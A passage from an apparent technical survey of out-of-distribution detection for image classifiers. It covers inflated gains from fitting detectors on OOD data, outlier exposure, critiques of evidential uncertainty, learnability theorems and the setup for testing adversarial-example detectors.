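They ran this on 11 public ImageNet backbones (trained networks whose features a detector reads) with the five OOD datasets in OpenOOD's ImageNet suite. For CIFAR-100, they trained six architectures three times each and used six OOD datasets. Their reference point was VarRatio, the ratio of distance to variance described earlier, which has zero inflation by construction because it has nothing to fit.

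The table gives AUROC in per cent. The 13 summary scores include the distance to the nearest class, the energy, and the gap between the two largest logits.

| Detector | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | Inflation | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, nothing fitted | 89.13 | 89.13 | 0.00 | 80.84 | 80.84 | 0.00 |
| One constant, tuned on the designated validation dataset | 89.40 | 89.41 | −0.02 | 80.74 | 80.73 | 0.01 |
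| One constant, tuned on the test's OOD dataset | 89.91 | 89.39 | 0.52 | 82.28 | 80.75 | 1.53 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 1.94 | 85.23 | 80.42 | 4.80 |
| Small neural network on the same 13 scores | 93.37 | 89.84 | 3.53 | 87.62 | 79.77 | 7.85 |
| Linear fit on the features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 7.26 | 94.51 | 74.70 | 19.82 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on the features appears to beat VarRatio by 9.8 points, but the gain shrinks to 2.5 points on an OOD dataset it was not fitted on. The smaller gain is real and appears on all 11 backbones. On CIFAR-100, every fitted detector in the table scores below VarRatio on average under the hold-out protocol.

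The difference is larger at a fixed threshold. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the linear fit on ImageNet features accepts 5% of OOD images under the within protocol and 35% under the hold-out protocol. On CIFAR-100, the rates are 26% and 80%. An operator who relied on the within figure for ImageNet would accept seven times as many OOD images as expected.

Tuning one constant on the designated validation dataset produces no measurable inflation, which supports the usual practice for detectors with a single setting. This comparison has a small flaw, because Lee and Kang's designated datasets, OpenImage-O and Tiny ImageNet, are also test datasets, so one of the five ImageNet results and one of the six CIFAR-100 results come from a dataset the constant was tuned on. The constant also achieves little, beating VarRatio by 0.27 points on ImageNet and trailing it by 0.10 on CIFAR-100.

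A shortage of fitting data does not explain the inflation, because the hold-out fit pools several datasets and so usually uses more OOD images than the within fit. The exception is when SSB-hard is held out, since it supplies more than half of the ImageNet suite's OOD images. The linear fit on features has its largest ImageNet inflation on SSB-hard, at 15.1 points, but its inflation is positive on every other dataset too.

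An operator who knows where unfamiliar images will come from could fit on images from that source and expect a result close to the within figure. In a factory, for example, the only unfamiliar images might show parts from the next production line.

### A third dataset in earlier tests

In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) proposed fitting a detector on a source dataset and one OOD dataset, then testing it on the source and a different OOD dataset. They compared results on 46 pairs of datasets with results on 308 triplets.

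The clearest case was a neural network trained only to distinguish the source dataset from one OOD dataset. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its accuracy fell to 68% with a different OOD dataset, where guessing would give 50%. In general, the more freedom a method had to fit OOD data, the more its accuracy was overstated. ODIN did best on realistic images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

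These accuracies are not directly comparable with Lee and Kang's AUROCs. Shafaei and colleagues also chose the threshold on the fitting datasets, so a detector could lose accuracy because its threshold was wrong for the new dataset, even if it still ranked the images well. Their test is therefore closer to ordinary use, but it does not separate errors caused by a bad threshold from errors caused by a bad score.

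### What the fitted detector learns

Lee and Kang found that the number of parameters explains little of the inflation. They gave the same 13 summary scores to networks with between 13 and about 540,000 parameters. From the smallest network to the largest, inflation on ImageNet rose from 1.9 to 3.6 points, while the hold-out AUROC barely changed, from 90.2% to 89.8%.

Whether the detector could identify which class an image resembled mattered more. For an ImageNet classifier, the distances from an image to the thousand class means form a list in a fixed class order. A detector fitted on this list can learn, for example, that OOD images from one dataset tend to lie close to "daisy". This would help it detect other photographs of plants but not photographs of textures. Sorting the distances from smallest to largest removes the class labels while keeping the nearest distance and the spread.

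Lee and Kang therefore fitted the same linear rule to sorted and unsorted lists. Both contain the same numbers, plus one for the length of the feature vector:

| Class distances | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | Inflation | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 92.05 | 88.94 | 3.11 | 86.85 | 80.02 | 6.83 |
| Unsorted | 98.44 | 90.11 | 8.33 | 92.95 | 76.12 | 16.83 |

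The unsorted list inflated the gain more than the sorted list on all 17 backbones. It also gave the better hold-out result on ImageNet, so information about classes has some use in detecting new kinds of images. That advantage is fragile, because the sorted list did better when Lee and Kang fixed the penalty on large weights instead of choosing it from the data.

A further control replaced the 13 summary scores with 13 random directions in feature space, which, unlike the scores, can indicate which class an image resembles. With the same number of inputs and parameters, inflation rose from 1.9 to 10.9 points on ImageNet and from 4.8 to 20.4 points on CIFAR-100.

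The random directions make a poor detector, with a hold-out AUROC of only 58% on ImageNet, so Lee and Kang checked whether poor detection alone leads to more inflation. They compared two CIFAR-100 detectors whose hold-out AUROCs were both 4.7 points below VarRatio's. Inflation was 16.8 points for the detector that could use class identity and 4.1 points for the other.

### A formula for the inflation

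For a linear score, the inflation follows from simple geometry. Suppose the features of ID images and of each OOD dataset form clouds of the same shape, and rescale the feature space so that every cloud has a variance of 1 in every direction. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the centre of the ID cloud to the centre of OOD dataset $t$. A linear score multiplies the features by a weight vector $w$. It separates the average ID and OOD scores by $w \cdot \Delta_t$, and within each cloud the scores have a standard deviation of $\|w\|$. On the $d'$ scale, which measures separation in standard deviations, this gives

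$$d' = \frac{w \cdot \Delta_t}{\|w\|}$$

The within fit sees dataset $t$, so its best choice is to point $w$ along $\Delta_t$. The separation is then $\|\Delta_t\|$, the largest any linear score can reach. The hold-out fit sees only the other datasets and points $w$ along their average displacement $\bar\Delta$. If $\theta_t$ is the angle between $\bar\Delta$ and $\Delta_t$, the separation is $\|\Delta_t\|\cos\theta_t$. Subtracting gives

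$$d'_{\text{within}} - d'_{\text{hold-out}} = \|\Delta_t\|\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

Suppose the other datasets lie, on average, along the first axis of a two-dimensional feature space, and dataset $t$ is displaced by (1.8, 2.4). This displacement has length 3, and its cosine with the first axis is 1.8/3 = 0.6. The within fit reaches a separation of 3 and the hold-out fit only 1.8, so the inflation is 3 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.2 standard deviations. From the within fit to the hold-out fit, AUROC falls from 98.3% to 89.8%, and the share of OOD images accepted at 95% ID coverage rises from 9% to 44%. With a cosine of 0.9, the hold-out AUROC would be 97.2%, and the inflation only about one percentage point.

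The formula explains why sorting helps. Two OOD datasets may lie near different classes but at similar distances from them. Their displacements point in different directions when the distances are unsorted, but sorting makes them nearly parallel. Across all the inputs Lee and Kang tried, the cosine between displacements averaged 0.91 for inputs that omit class identity and 0.42 for those that include it.

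It also explains why a detector with a larger displacement can have a smaller inflation. The 13 summary scores had an average displacement of 1.61 and a cosine of 0.891, which predicts an inflation of about 0.18 standard deviations, and the measured inflation was 0.17. The 13 random directions had a displacement of only 0.55 but a cosine of 0.403, which predicts 0.33, and the measured inflation was 0.41.

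Across 274 combinations of inputs and ImageNet backbones, the predicted and measured inflation had a rank correlation of 0.973, but the measured inflation ranged from three quarters to five thirds of the predicted value. A researcher can use the formula to find fits that are likely to inflate a gain, without running the hold-out protocol. But the formula requires images from dataset $t$, so it can't predict the loss on a source nobody has collected.

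Lee and Kang acknowledge several limits. They tried only linear fits and one kind of neural network, and the formula applies to the networks only by analogy. They could not retrain the public ImageNet backbones with new seeds, and two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a general claim. The inflation also depends on how many OOD datasets are used for fitting. For unsorted distances on ImageNet, it fell from 13.7 points with one fitting dataset to 8.3 with four, and was still falling. A broader collection would probably reduce it further, but these benchmarks can't show by how much.

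### Outlier exposure and the choice of stand-ins

Outlier exposure is a bet that a broad collection of stand-in OOD images will teach the classifier to be uncertain about other unfamiliar images too. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes the training objective as the usual classification loss plus a term that encourages equal probabilities for all classes on the stand-ins. With cross-entropy for both terms, it is

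$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{stand-in}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the stand-ins. With three classes, a stand-in with logits 10, 5 and 0 costs 5.0 before weighting, while one with equal probabilities costs 1.1. The network can therefore lower its loss by becoming less confident about stand-ins.

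Training on stand-ins for OOD data works very well on small benchmarks. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without 300,000 random images as stand-ins. Adding these images raised the average AUROC of maximum softmax probability over six OOD datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%, but lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.5% to 94.2%.

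The advantage mostly disappeared with larger images and a ResNet-50. The table shows the AUROC of the maximum logit, with new classes as the OOD data. The last column averages easy and hard splits of ImageNet and of three image collections, one each of birds, cars and aircraft.

| Training | ImageNet, easy new classes | ImageNet, hard new classes | Average over all four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
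| Ordinary | 80.3% | 75.1% | 84.1% |
| Outlier exposure with Places scenes | 82.4% | 75.6% | 80.8% |
| Outlier exposure with YFCC15M, a large photo collection | 79.4% | 72.6% | 71.1% |

Using Places images as stand-ins for OOD data helped slightly on ImageNet but worsened detection on the specialised collections. This is unsurprising, since Places contains scenes, which have little in common with an unknown species of bird. The average therefore makes the stand-ins look worse than they are for a general-purpose classifier, though even on ImageNet the gain was far smaller than on CIFAR-10.

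Wang, Vaze and Han attribute the difference to how closely the stand-ins resemble the test data. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the nearest neighbours of OOD test images were mostly stand-ins, but this was not consistently true in the larger test. Detection also got worse as the distance between stand-ins and test data grew. When they replaced the 300,000 images with YFCC15M for CIFAR-10 as well, the results did not improve. This supports their explanation, because the classifier's task stayed the same.

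In OpenOOD v1.5, outlier exposure on ImageNet-200 helped only on near-OOD images, which fits this pattern because the stand-in outliers came from 800 other ImageNet classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) likewise reports gains on most datasets of new classes but none on MNIST, and a significant loss of accuracy on ID images.

A classifier may also learn differences in image style instead of content. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detectors trained with stand-in OOD images tend to overfit to the covariate shift between datasets. It describes a benchmark, SCOOD, that mixes unlabelled ID images into the stand-ins, so a detector can no longer succeed by rejecting all of them.

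The original form of outlier exposure allows stand-ins to overlap with the test's OOD data. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) forbids this in its benchmark because overlap would inflate AUROC. Detectors tested on near-OOD data must use far-OOD stand-ins, and vice versa. For text, researchers can use C4, a huge collection of web pages, but *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that other fields may have no such collection. For instance, a factory can easily record its machines running normally, but not every sound they might make when they break.

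### Tuning without OOD data

One way to avoid the problem is to use part of the training data as a stand-in for OOD data. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) leave out some classes, retrain the classifier on the rest and treat the missing classes as OOD. They repeat this with different random choices of classes and search for the detector settings that work best on average. They then use those settings with the original classifier, which was trained on every class.

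They were responding to unstable OpenOOD results. When they tuned the same detectors on different OOD datasets, the error rates changed enough to alter the ranking. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters, also notes this sensitivity and says researchers had largely neglected tuning without OOD data until recently.

Mondal and colleagues compared tuning on left-out classes with tuning on two substitutes that are easier to produce, images of random noise and adversarially altered ID images. Left-out classes had the clearest advantage for PLF and VRA, detectors that reshape the features using seven and three constants respectively. For each detector, left-out classes gave the best AUROC on 10 of the 12 CIFAR test datasets. With PLF on CIFAR-100, tuning on noise gave an AUROC of 52% on handwritten digits, almost chance,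 while tuning on left-out classes gave 79%. For detectors with a single constant, no substitute was consistently best.

They also compared their method with OpenOOD's usual tuning and concluded that switching to theirs caused no appreciable loss, but their ImageNet results are mixed. For all five detectors, on both ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, the far-OOD AUROC fell by 0.3 to 3.4 points. The near-OOD AUROC rose in eight of the ten cases, mostly by less than a point. Left-out classes come from the same collection as the ID images, so tuning on them may work well for near-OOD images but poorly for far-OOD ones. Part of the fall could also be due to inflated far-OOD scores under the usual tuning, because OpenOOD tunes on images from OpenImage-O, which belongs to the far-OOD group. These averages can't separate the two explanations.

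The method takes a lot of computation, since it required retraining 50 classifiers for CIFAR-10. Lee and Kang also tried using it to choose their single constant on CIFAR-100. The resulting detector did worse than VarRatio, and the chosen value varied tenfold depending on which classes they left out.

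## Whether the score measures unfamiliarity

Even when the detector is not fitted on OOD data, a high AUROC shows only that the score tends to rank OOD inputs above in-distribution ones. Researchers who describe a score as epistemic uncertainty make the stronger claim that a higher score means the model has learned less about the input. By definition, this uncertainty should shrink as the training set grows and, on familiar images, vanish with unlimited data.

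### What evidential training converges to

In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) worked out what an evidential network would output if training succeeded perfectly on unlimited data. They first showed that several losses with different justifications, including those of Posterior Networks and a later version of Prior Networks, train the network toward the same target. For an image labelled $y$, the output should be close to the distribution $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_0 + \nu e_y)$, where $\alpha_0$ usually has a 1 for every class, $e_y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, and $\nu$ is a fixed amount of evidence. The researcher sets $\nu = 1/\lambda$ by choosing $\lambda$, the weight of the loss's penalty.

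Very similar images may carry different labels, so the network has to compromise between the targets for those labels. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true class probabilities for image $x$. Apart from a constant, the log density of the target for label $y$ is

$$\sum_k \big(\alpha_{0,k} - 1 + \nu\, e_{y,k}\big)\log p_k$$

Averaging this over the labels replaces $e_{y,k}$ with $\eta_k(x)$, and the result is the log density of another Dirichlet distribution. The network's best possible output is therefore

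$$\alpha^*(x) = \alpha_0 + \nu\,\eta(x)$$

The number of training images does not appear in this formula, so more of them would not lower the vacuity. With three classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, a clear picture of a cat gets $\alpha = (101, 1, 1)$, and a picture equally likely to show a cat or a dog gets $(51, 51, 1)$. Both have a vacuity of 3/103, or 0.03. With $\lambda = 0.1$, both would have a vacuity of 3/13, or 0.23.

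The measure of aleatoric uncertainty also depends on $\lambda$. If an image is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, the aleatoric uncertainty should be 1 bit and the epistemic uncertainty should be zero. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the best output gives 0.94 bits of aleatoric and 0.06 bits of epistemic uncertainty. At $\lambda = 0.01$, it gives 0.99 and 0.01 bits.

Shen and colleagues checked both predictions by training evidential networks on increasingly large datasets. Accuracy rose with dataset size, but the average mutual information on test images stayed almost constant. Changing $\lambda$ changed the estimated aleatoric uncertainty, which should be a property of the data.

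The formula for $\alpha^*$ does not cover Sensoy and colleagues' squared-error loss. Shen and colleagues prove only that a fixed target exists for that loss, and they simplify it by penalising evidence for every class, whereas the original penalises evidence only for the incorrect classes. Under the original loss, an image with an unambiguous label has no finite target, because more evidence for the correct class always lowers the loss. The image's vacuity then depends on details such as when training stops, so it is no better as a measure of knowledge.

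### Why labels alone are not enough

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman had raised the problem earlier, in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (2022). According to Shen and colleagues, they required a network's uncertainty to fall as data accumulate and its distribution to narrow to a single point in the limit. With no penalty in the loss, the best distribution is a single point however few images the network has seen. With a large penalty, it never narrows to a point. Bengs and colleagues also argued that a small penalty violates the first requirement, but Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs of both claims about penalties. Once the error is corrected, the claim about small penalties no longer holds, but the claim about large ones does, and the formula for $\alpha^*$ extends it to every positive penalty.

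In a second paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs and colleagues argued that virtually no loss of the usual kind can reward a network for reporting the true distribution over class probabilities. For example, suppose one bag holds only fair coins, and another holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. If each coin is tossed once, both bags produce heads half the time, so no loss computed from the tosses can distinguish the bags. Training images normally have one label each, like coins tossed once. Shen and colleagues point out that the result does not apply if the network can train on the target distribution itself.

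Jürgens and colleagues (2024) proposed such a target in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* The target is the spread of predictions that many ordinary classifiers would make for one image if each were trained on a fresh training set of the same size. This spread is the uncertainty that comes from having only that much data. It normally narrows as the training sets grow, which an evidential network with a fixed $\lambda$ cannot match.

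Nobody can draw unlimited fresh training sets, so Shen and colleagues approximate them with 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training data, and train a classifier on each. They then distil the classifiers into a single evidential network, which they train to reproduce the distribution of the 100 predictions. This network's mutual information did fall towards zero as they added training data. The method requires training 101 networks in total, although the final network needs only one pass per image.

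The table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over four OOD datasets: house numbers, clothes, Tiny ImageNet and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Belief Matching is an evidential method trained only on ID images. NatPN is a later version of the Posterior Network.

| Method | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, later version | 76.0% | 79.8% |
| Posterior Network | 91.8% | 92.7% |
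| NatPN | 20.0% | 63.0% |
| EDL | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| Belief Matching | 94.3% | 94.1% |
| Distilled ensemble | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Distilled subsets (the remedy) | 94.9% | 94.5% |

The distilled ensemble beats Belief Matching by only about half a point, even though Belief Matching's uncertainty does not shrink with more data. On CIFAR-100, the distilled ensemble beats the best undistilled method by about 5 points on mutual information, so faithful uncertainty may help more on harder tasks. But distillation also changes training in other ways, and distilling a dropout network's outputs instead gave poor results on both datasets.

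NatPN's 20% is far below chance, so its mutual information was usually lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Differential entropy, computed from the same distributions, was usually higher for the unfamiliar images. Both are standard measures of epistemic uncertainty, so at least one of them was not measuring it here.

### Why evidential networks still detect unfamiliar images

The formula for $\alpha^*$ applies only to images from the training source, so it does not explain why evidential networks do well on OOD benchmarks. Shen and colleagues explain those results by comparing the networks with energy-based detectors. If each $\alpha_k$ is the exponential of a logit, the energy is $-\log S$, where $S$ is the sum of the $\alpha_k$. Vacuity is $K/S$, so it ranks images in the same order. Evidential training pushes $S$ up to about $\nu$ on familiar images, and the detector works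 if $S$ happens to stay lower on unfamiliar ones.

Two of their experiments support this explanation. On CIFAR-10, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.0001 improved detection for the evidential methods they tested, as expected if a higher target for familiar images creates more contrast. Detection was about as good when they replaced the evidential loss with a plain squared error between the logarithms of the network's $\alpha$ and its target, so the statistical justification for the loss seems to matter little for detection.

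Sometimes $S$ does not stay lower. On synthetic points in two dimensions, Belief Matching could not distinguish between regions with and without training data. A Posterior Network failed as described earlier, by mapping unfamiliar images into regions of its feature space occupied by familiar ones.

### Unusual features and unclear labels

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends the objection to nearly every score computed from a classifier. Some scores, such as Mahalanobis distance, test whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, while others, such as maximum softmax probability, test whether it is unclear which known label fits. Neither kind tests whether the image came from another distribution, and training does not reward a classifier for learning features that would reveal this unless they also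 help to separate its own classes.

To show a failure of the first kind, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The network's task had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

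For the second kind, they trained a small network on cars and trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks, so no score based on that confidence could separate the two. The opposite error also occurs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects from the thousand classes, so the correct label is unclear even though the image is in-distribution. When Li, Lu and colleagues compared such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, scores based on the logits reached an AUROC of only about 60%.

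The small experiments show that these failures can happen, but their setup makes failure likely, since a network trained on three classes has little reason to learn varied features. Some of the larger tests have other problems. One example of overconfidence on ImageNet is the "striped" class of Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found a zebra in that class, and zebras are an ImageNet class. In a language test, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI when it accepted 95% of familiar ones, which is what random scores would give. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its pairs could be correct. The model also accepted 83–88% of pairs from QNLI, which is stronger evidence of failure because QNLI is based on a different task, question answering.

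To estimate how much of the error comes from missing information, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any score based on those features. That is too strong a claim, because a nonlinear rule might separate images that a linear one cannot.

A second source of error, which is easier to establish, is that the ordinary Mahalanobis distance obscures useful information in the features. Restricting it to the 32 to 256 feature directions that worked best for a given OOD dataset raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so choosing the best directions requires knowing the OOD data. This agrees with Lee and Kang's finding that OOD datasets differ from the training data in different directions.

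Modelling the familiar data directly does not solve the problem either. Li, Lu and colleagues give an example in which ID values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD values follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the ID data gives higher OOD scores to values further from 0 in either direction, and reaches an AUROC of 86%. A badly wrong model whose mean is far below 0 gives higher scores to larger values, and reaches 92%, the best possible. The perfect model does worse because it also gives high scores to very low values, which are rare in the ID data but even rarer in the OOD data.

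More generally, the best possible score is the likelihood ratio described earlier. Its numerator is the density of OOD inputs, which ID data give no information about, so any detector built without OOD data has to assume something about that density. The title's criticism, that such detectors answer the wrong question, therefore applies to all of them, and a user still has to choose an assumption that suits the inputs they expect.

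### Larger models, ensembles and outlier exposure

Larger models separate familiar from unfamiliar images better. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, a detector using the maximum logit of a ResNet-50 also accepted 80% of the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-OOD. For a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, the figure was 45%, which is a big improvement but still poor for a safety check. Even with that transformer, the linear classifier trained on both kinds of image fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC. Some of the gains from larger training sets may come from having seen the test images in training, because several models in a wider comparison had trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images.

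Li, Lu and colleagues object to ensembles on principle. They argue that with unlimited in-distribution data, a model becomes certain of its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty vanishes for every input, including unfamiliar images. They tested this by keeping a trained network's features fixed and estimating the uncertainty in a final linear layer that separated aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single model without an uncertainty estimate.

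Shen and colleagues expect the opposite. Their remedy relies on models that come to agree about familiar images as data accumulate but continue to disagree about unfamiliar ones. The dispute is over whether ID data determine how a model behaves on other inputs. For a linear layer on fixed features, they generally do, because the same few weights produce the output for every image. Deep networks are much more flexible, so many different ones can agree on all the familiar images and disagree elsewhere. The linear-layer experiment therefore doesn't show whether deep ensembles, which Li, Lu and colleagues did not test, would disagree on unfamiliar images. But Shen and colleagues do not prove that separately trained networks will disagree, and the networks in the ensemble described earlier all classified the letter I as a 1.

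Outlier exposure can lower a classifier's accuracy on unusual pictures of familiar classes, and detection benchmarks don't measure this loss. Li, Lu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without stand-in OOD images, then tested them on pictures of the same ten classes from other collections and on blurred or otherwise corrupted copies. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these pictures by more than 10%. A classifier trained to give low confidence to anything unusual may also give low confidence to unusual pictures it could have labelled correctly.

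In another experiment, the classifier had an extra class for unfamiliar objects. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked what any method could achieve if it trained only on ID data. Let $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ be the error rate of a rule $h$ on ID inputs, $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ its error rate on OOD inputs, and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are OOD. The overall error rate is

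$$R^{\pi}(h) = (1-\pi)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

They call detection learnable if a single method's error approaches the lowest possible as the ID data grow, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration and every $\pi$. The method is not given $\pi$.

Their basic impossibility theorem concerns overlap. Write $f_I$ and $f_O$ for the densities of ID and OOD inputs. Detection is not learnable if both densities are positive on some region of non-zero size and

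$$\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) = \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h) = 0$$

Some inputs could come from either the ID or the OOD source. Some of the available rules make almost no errors on ID inputs, and others make almost none on OOD inputs.

Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, OOD inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 3, and a fraction $\pi$ of all inputs are OOD. A rule that accepts everything up to 2 has an error rate of $\pi/2$, and one that accepts only up to 1 has an error rate of $(1-\pi)/2$. When 10% of inputs are OOD, the first rule is wrong 5% of the time and the second 45%. When 90% are OOD, these rates are reversed. The ID data are the same in both cases, so we cannot choose between the rules from ID data alone.

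This difficulty comes from not knowing $\pi$. AUROC does not depend on $\pi$, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. If two possible OOD sources overlap with different parts of the ID data, the best ranking for one is not the best for the other, and a method without data from either source has no basis for choosing between the rankings.

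Detection is possible under a condition that Fang and colleagues call compatibility. For any $\epsilon > 0$, there must be a single rule $h_\epsilon$ that satisfies both

$$R^{\text{in}}(h_\epsilon) \le \inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R^{\text{out}}_D(h_\epsilon) \le \inf_h R^{\text{out}}_D(h) + \epsilon$$

for every OOD distribution $D$ that might accompany the ID data. One rule must therefore be nearly the best on familiar inputs and also nearly the best on every kind of unfamiliar input that could appear. If the inputs are bounded and only finitely many ID distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds.

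Such a rule is easy to find when there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) analyses the case in which every OOD input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible ID input. Its detector accepts an input if it is within $\tau$ of some training example. The detector never accepts an OOD input, and it accepts nearly all ID inputs as the training set grows. KNN also relies on the distance to training examples.

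Garov and Chaudhuri respond to the earlier pessimistic theorems mainly by letting the amount of data a method needs depend on the distribution, instead of requiring one amount that is enough for all distributions. Under this weaker standard, detection is learnable whenever there is a known gap $\tau$. It is also learnable without a gap if the two sources don't overlap and there is a known limit on how abruptly the density of one of them can change. When the ID density is smooth in this way, it must be low near the OOD inputs, so few ID inputs lie close to them. This gives near-OOD detection some theoretical support.

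But they also prove that ruling out overlap is not enough, even under the weaker standard, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data are more favourable than the worst case. Benchmark results fit this view, since many detectors do well on far-OOD images and much worse on near-OOD ones. The practical problem remains, because $\tau$ must be set in advance and cannot be determined from ID data alone. The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance. The features of the network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not separate dogs from cats, even though the two may be well separated as photographs.

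### Ranking without faithful uncertainty

A detector needs only a good ranking, and the CIFAR-10 results support defending evidential scores on that ground. An operator who wants to send the most suspect 5% of images to a person can use vacuity without believing that it measures ignorance. Shen and colleagues accept this use and recommend evidential methods as efficient OOD detectors.

The defence fails when people rely on the number itself. Suppose an engineer sets a system to refuse every image with a vacuity above 0.1. In the three-class example, a network trained with $\lambda = 0.01$ would give familiar images a vacuity of 0.03, so the system would accept them. Retraining the network on the same data with $\lambda = 0.1$ would raise their vacuity to 0.23, and the system would refuse them all. Collecting more training images would not bring the vacuity back down.

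A method's good ranking on one task also may not carry over to another, as Paplhám and colleagues showed in their comparison of uncertainty methods. We would expect this if detecting OOD inputs and measuring ignorance are separate tasks.

Later evidential methods change the loss, so parts of the criticism don't apply to them. Chen and colleagues' version has no penalty, so the formula for $\alpha^*$ no longer holds. However, the new loss does not tie the total evidence to the number of training images either, and it still rewards unlimited evidence for a clearly labelled image. The formula also doesn't cover Fisher-EDL, which did slightly worse than the original EDL in Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, with an average AUROC of 89.9% using mutual information as the score. A new loss may improve the ranking, but showing that the uncertainty measures the model's knowledge would take a different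 experiment, such as training on sets of increasing size and checking that the uncertainty falls on familiar images and stays high on unfamiliar ones.

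## How detection of adversarial examples is tested

A benchmark for unfamiliar images can use the same photographs for every detector, but an attacker has to make adversarial examples. A detector's result therefore depends on how much the attacker could change the images, what they knew and what they were trying to achieve. A detection rate of 90% means little unless the tester states these three conditions.

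### Budget, knowledge and success

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to an image, usually measured with the $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to four of the 255 brightness steps. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On the same scale, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.7. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, spread evenly over that image, changes each value by less than half a brightness step.

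Attackers also differ in what they know. Some know the classifier but don't know there is a detector. Others know how the detector works but not its fitted parameters, and the best informed know everything about it, including its threshold.

An attack on a classifier with a detector succeeds if the altered image $x'$ gets a wrong label $\hat y(x')$ and the detector accepts it. If the threshold $\lambda$ flags 5% of ordinary images, the attacker's success rate is

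$$P\big(\hat y(x') \neq y \ \text{ and } \ S(x') < \lambda\big)$$

Reporting only one of these conditions can mislead. If an attack changes the predicted label of only 2% of images, at most 2% can both have a changed label and go undetected, even if the detector flags only 10% of the altered images. The 10% figure alone would make the detector look useless. Some tests ignore the predicted label and let the attacker target only the detection score.

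### Attacks on the classifier and adaptive attacks

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step many times:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label $y$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step moves every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss. If the result exceeds the budget, $\Pi_\epsilon$ replaces it with the nearest image within the budget. The attack by Goodfellow and colleagues described earlier takes a single large step of this kind. Taking repeated small steps lets the attacker recompute the direction after each one and usually produces stronger examples.

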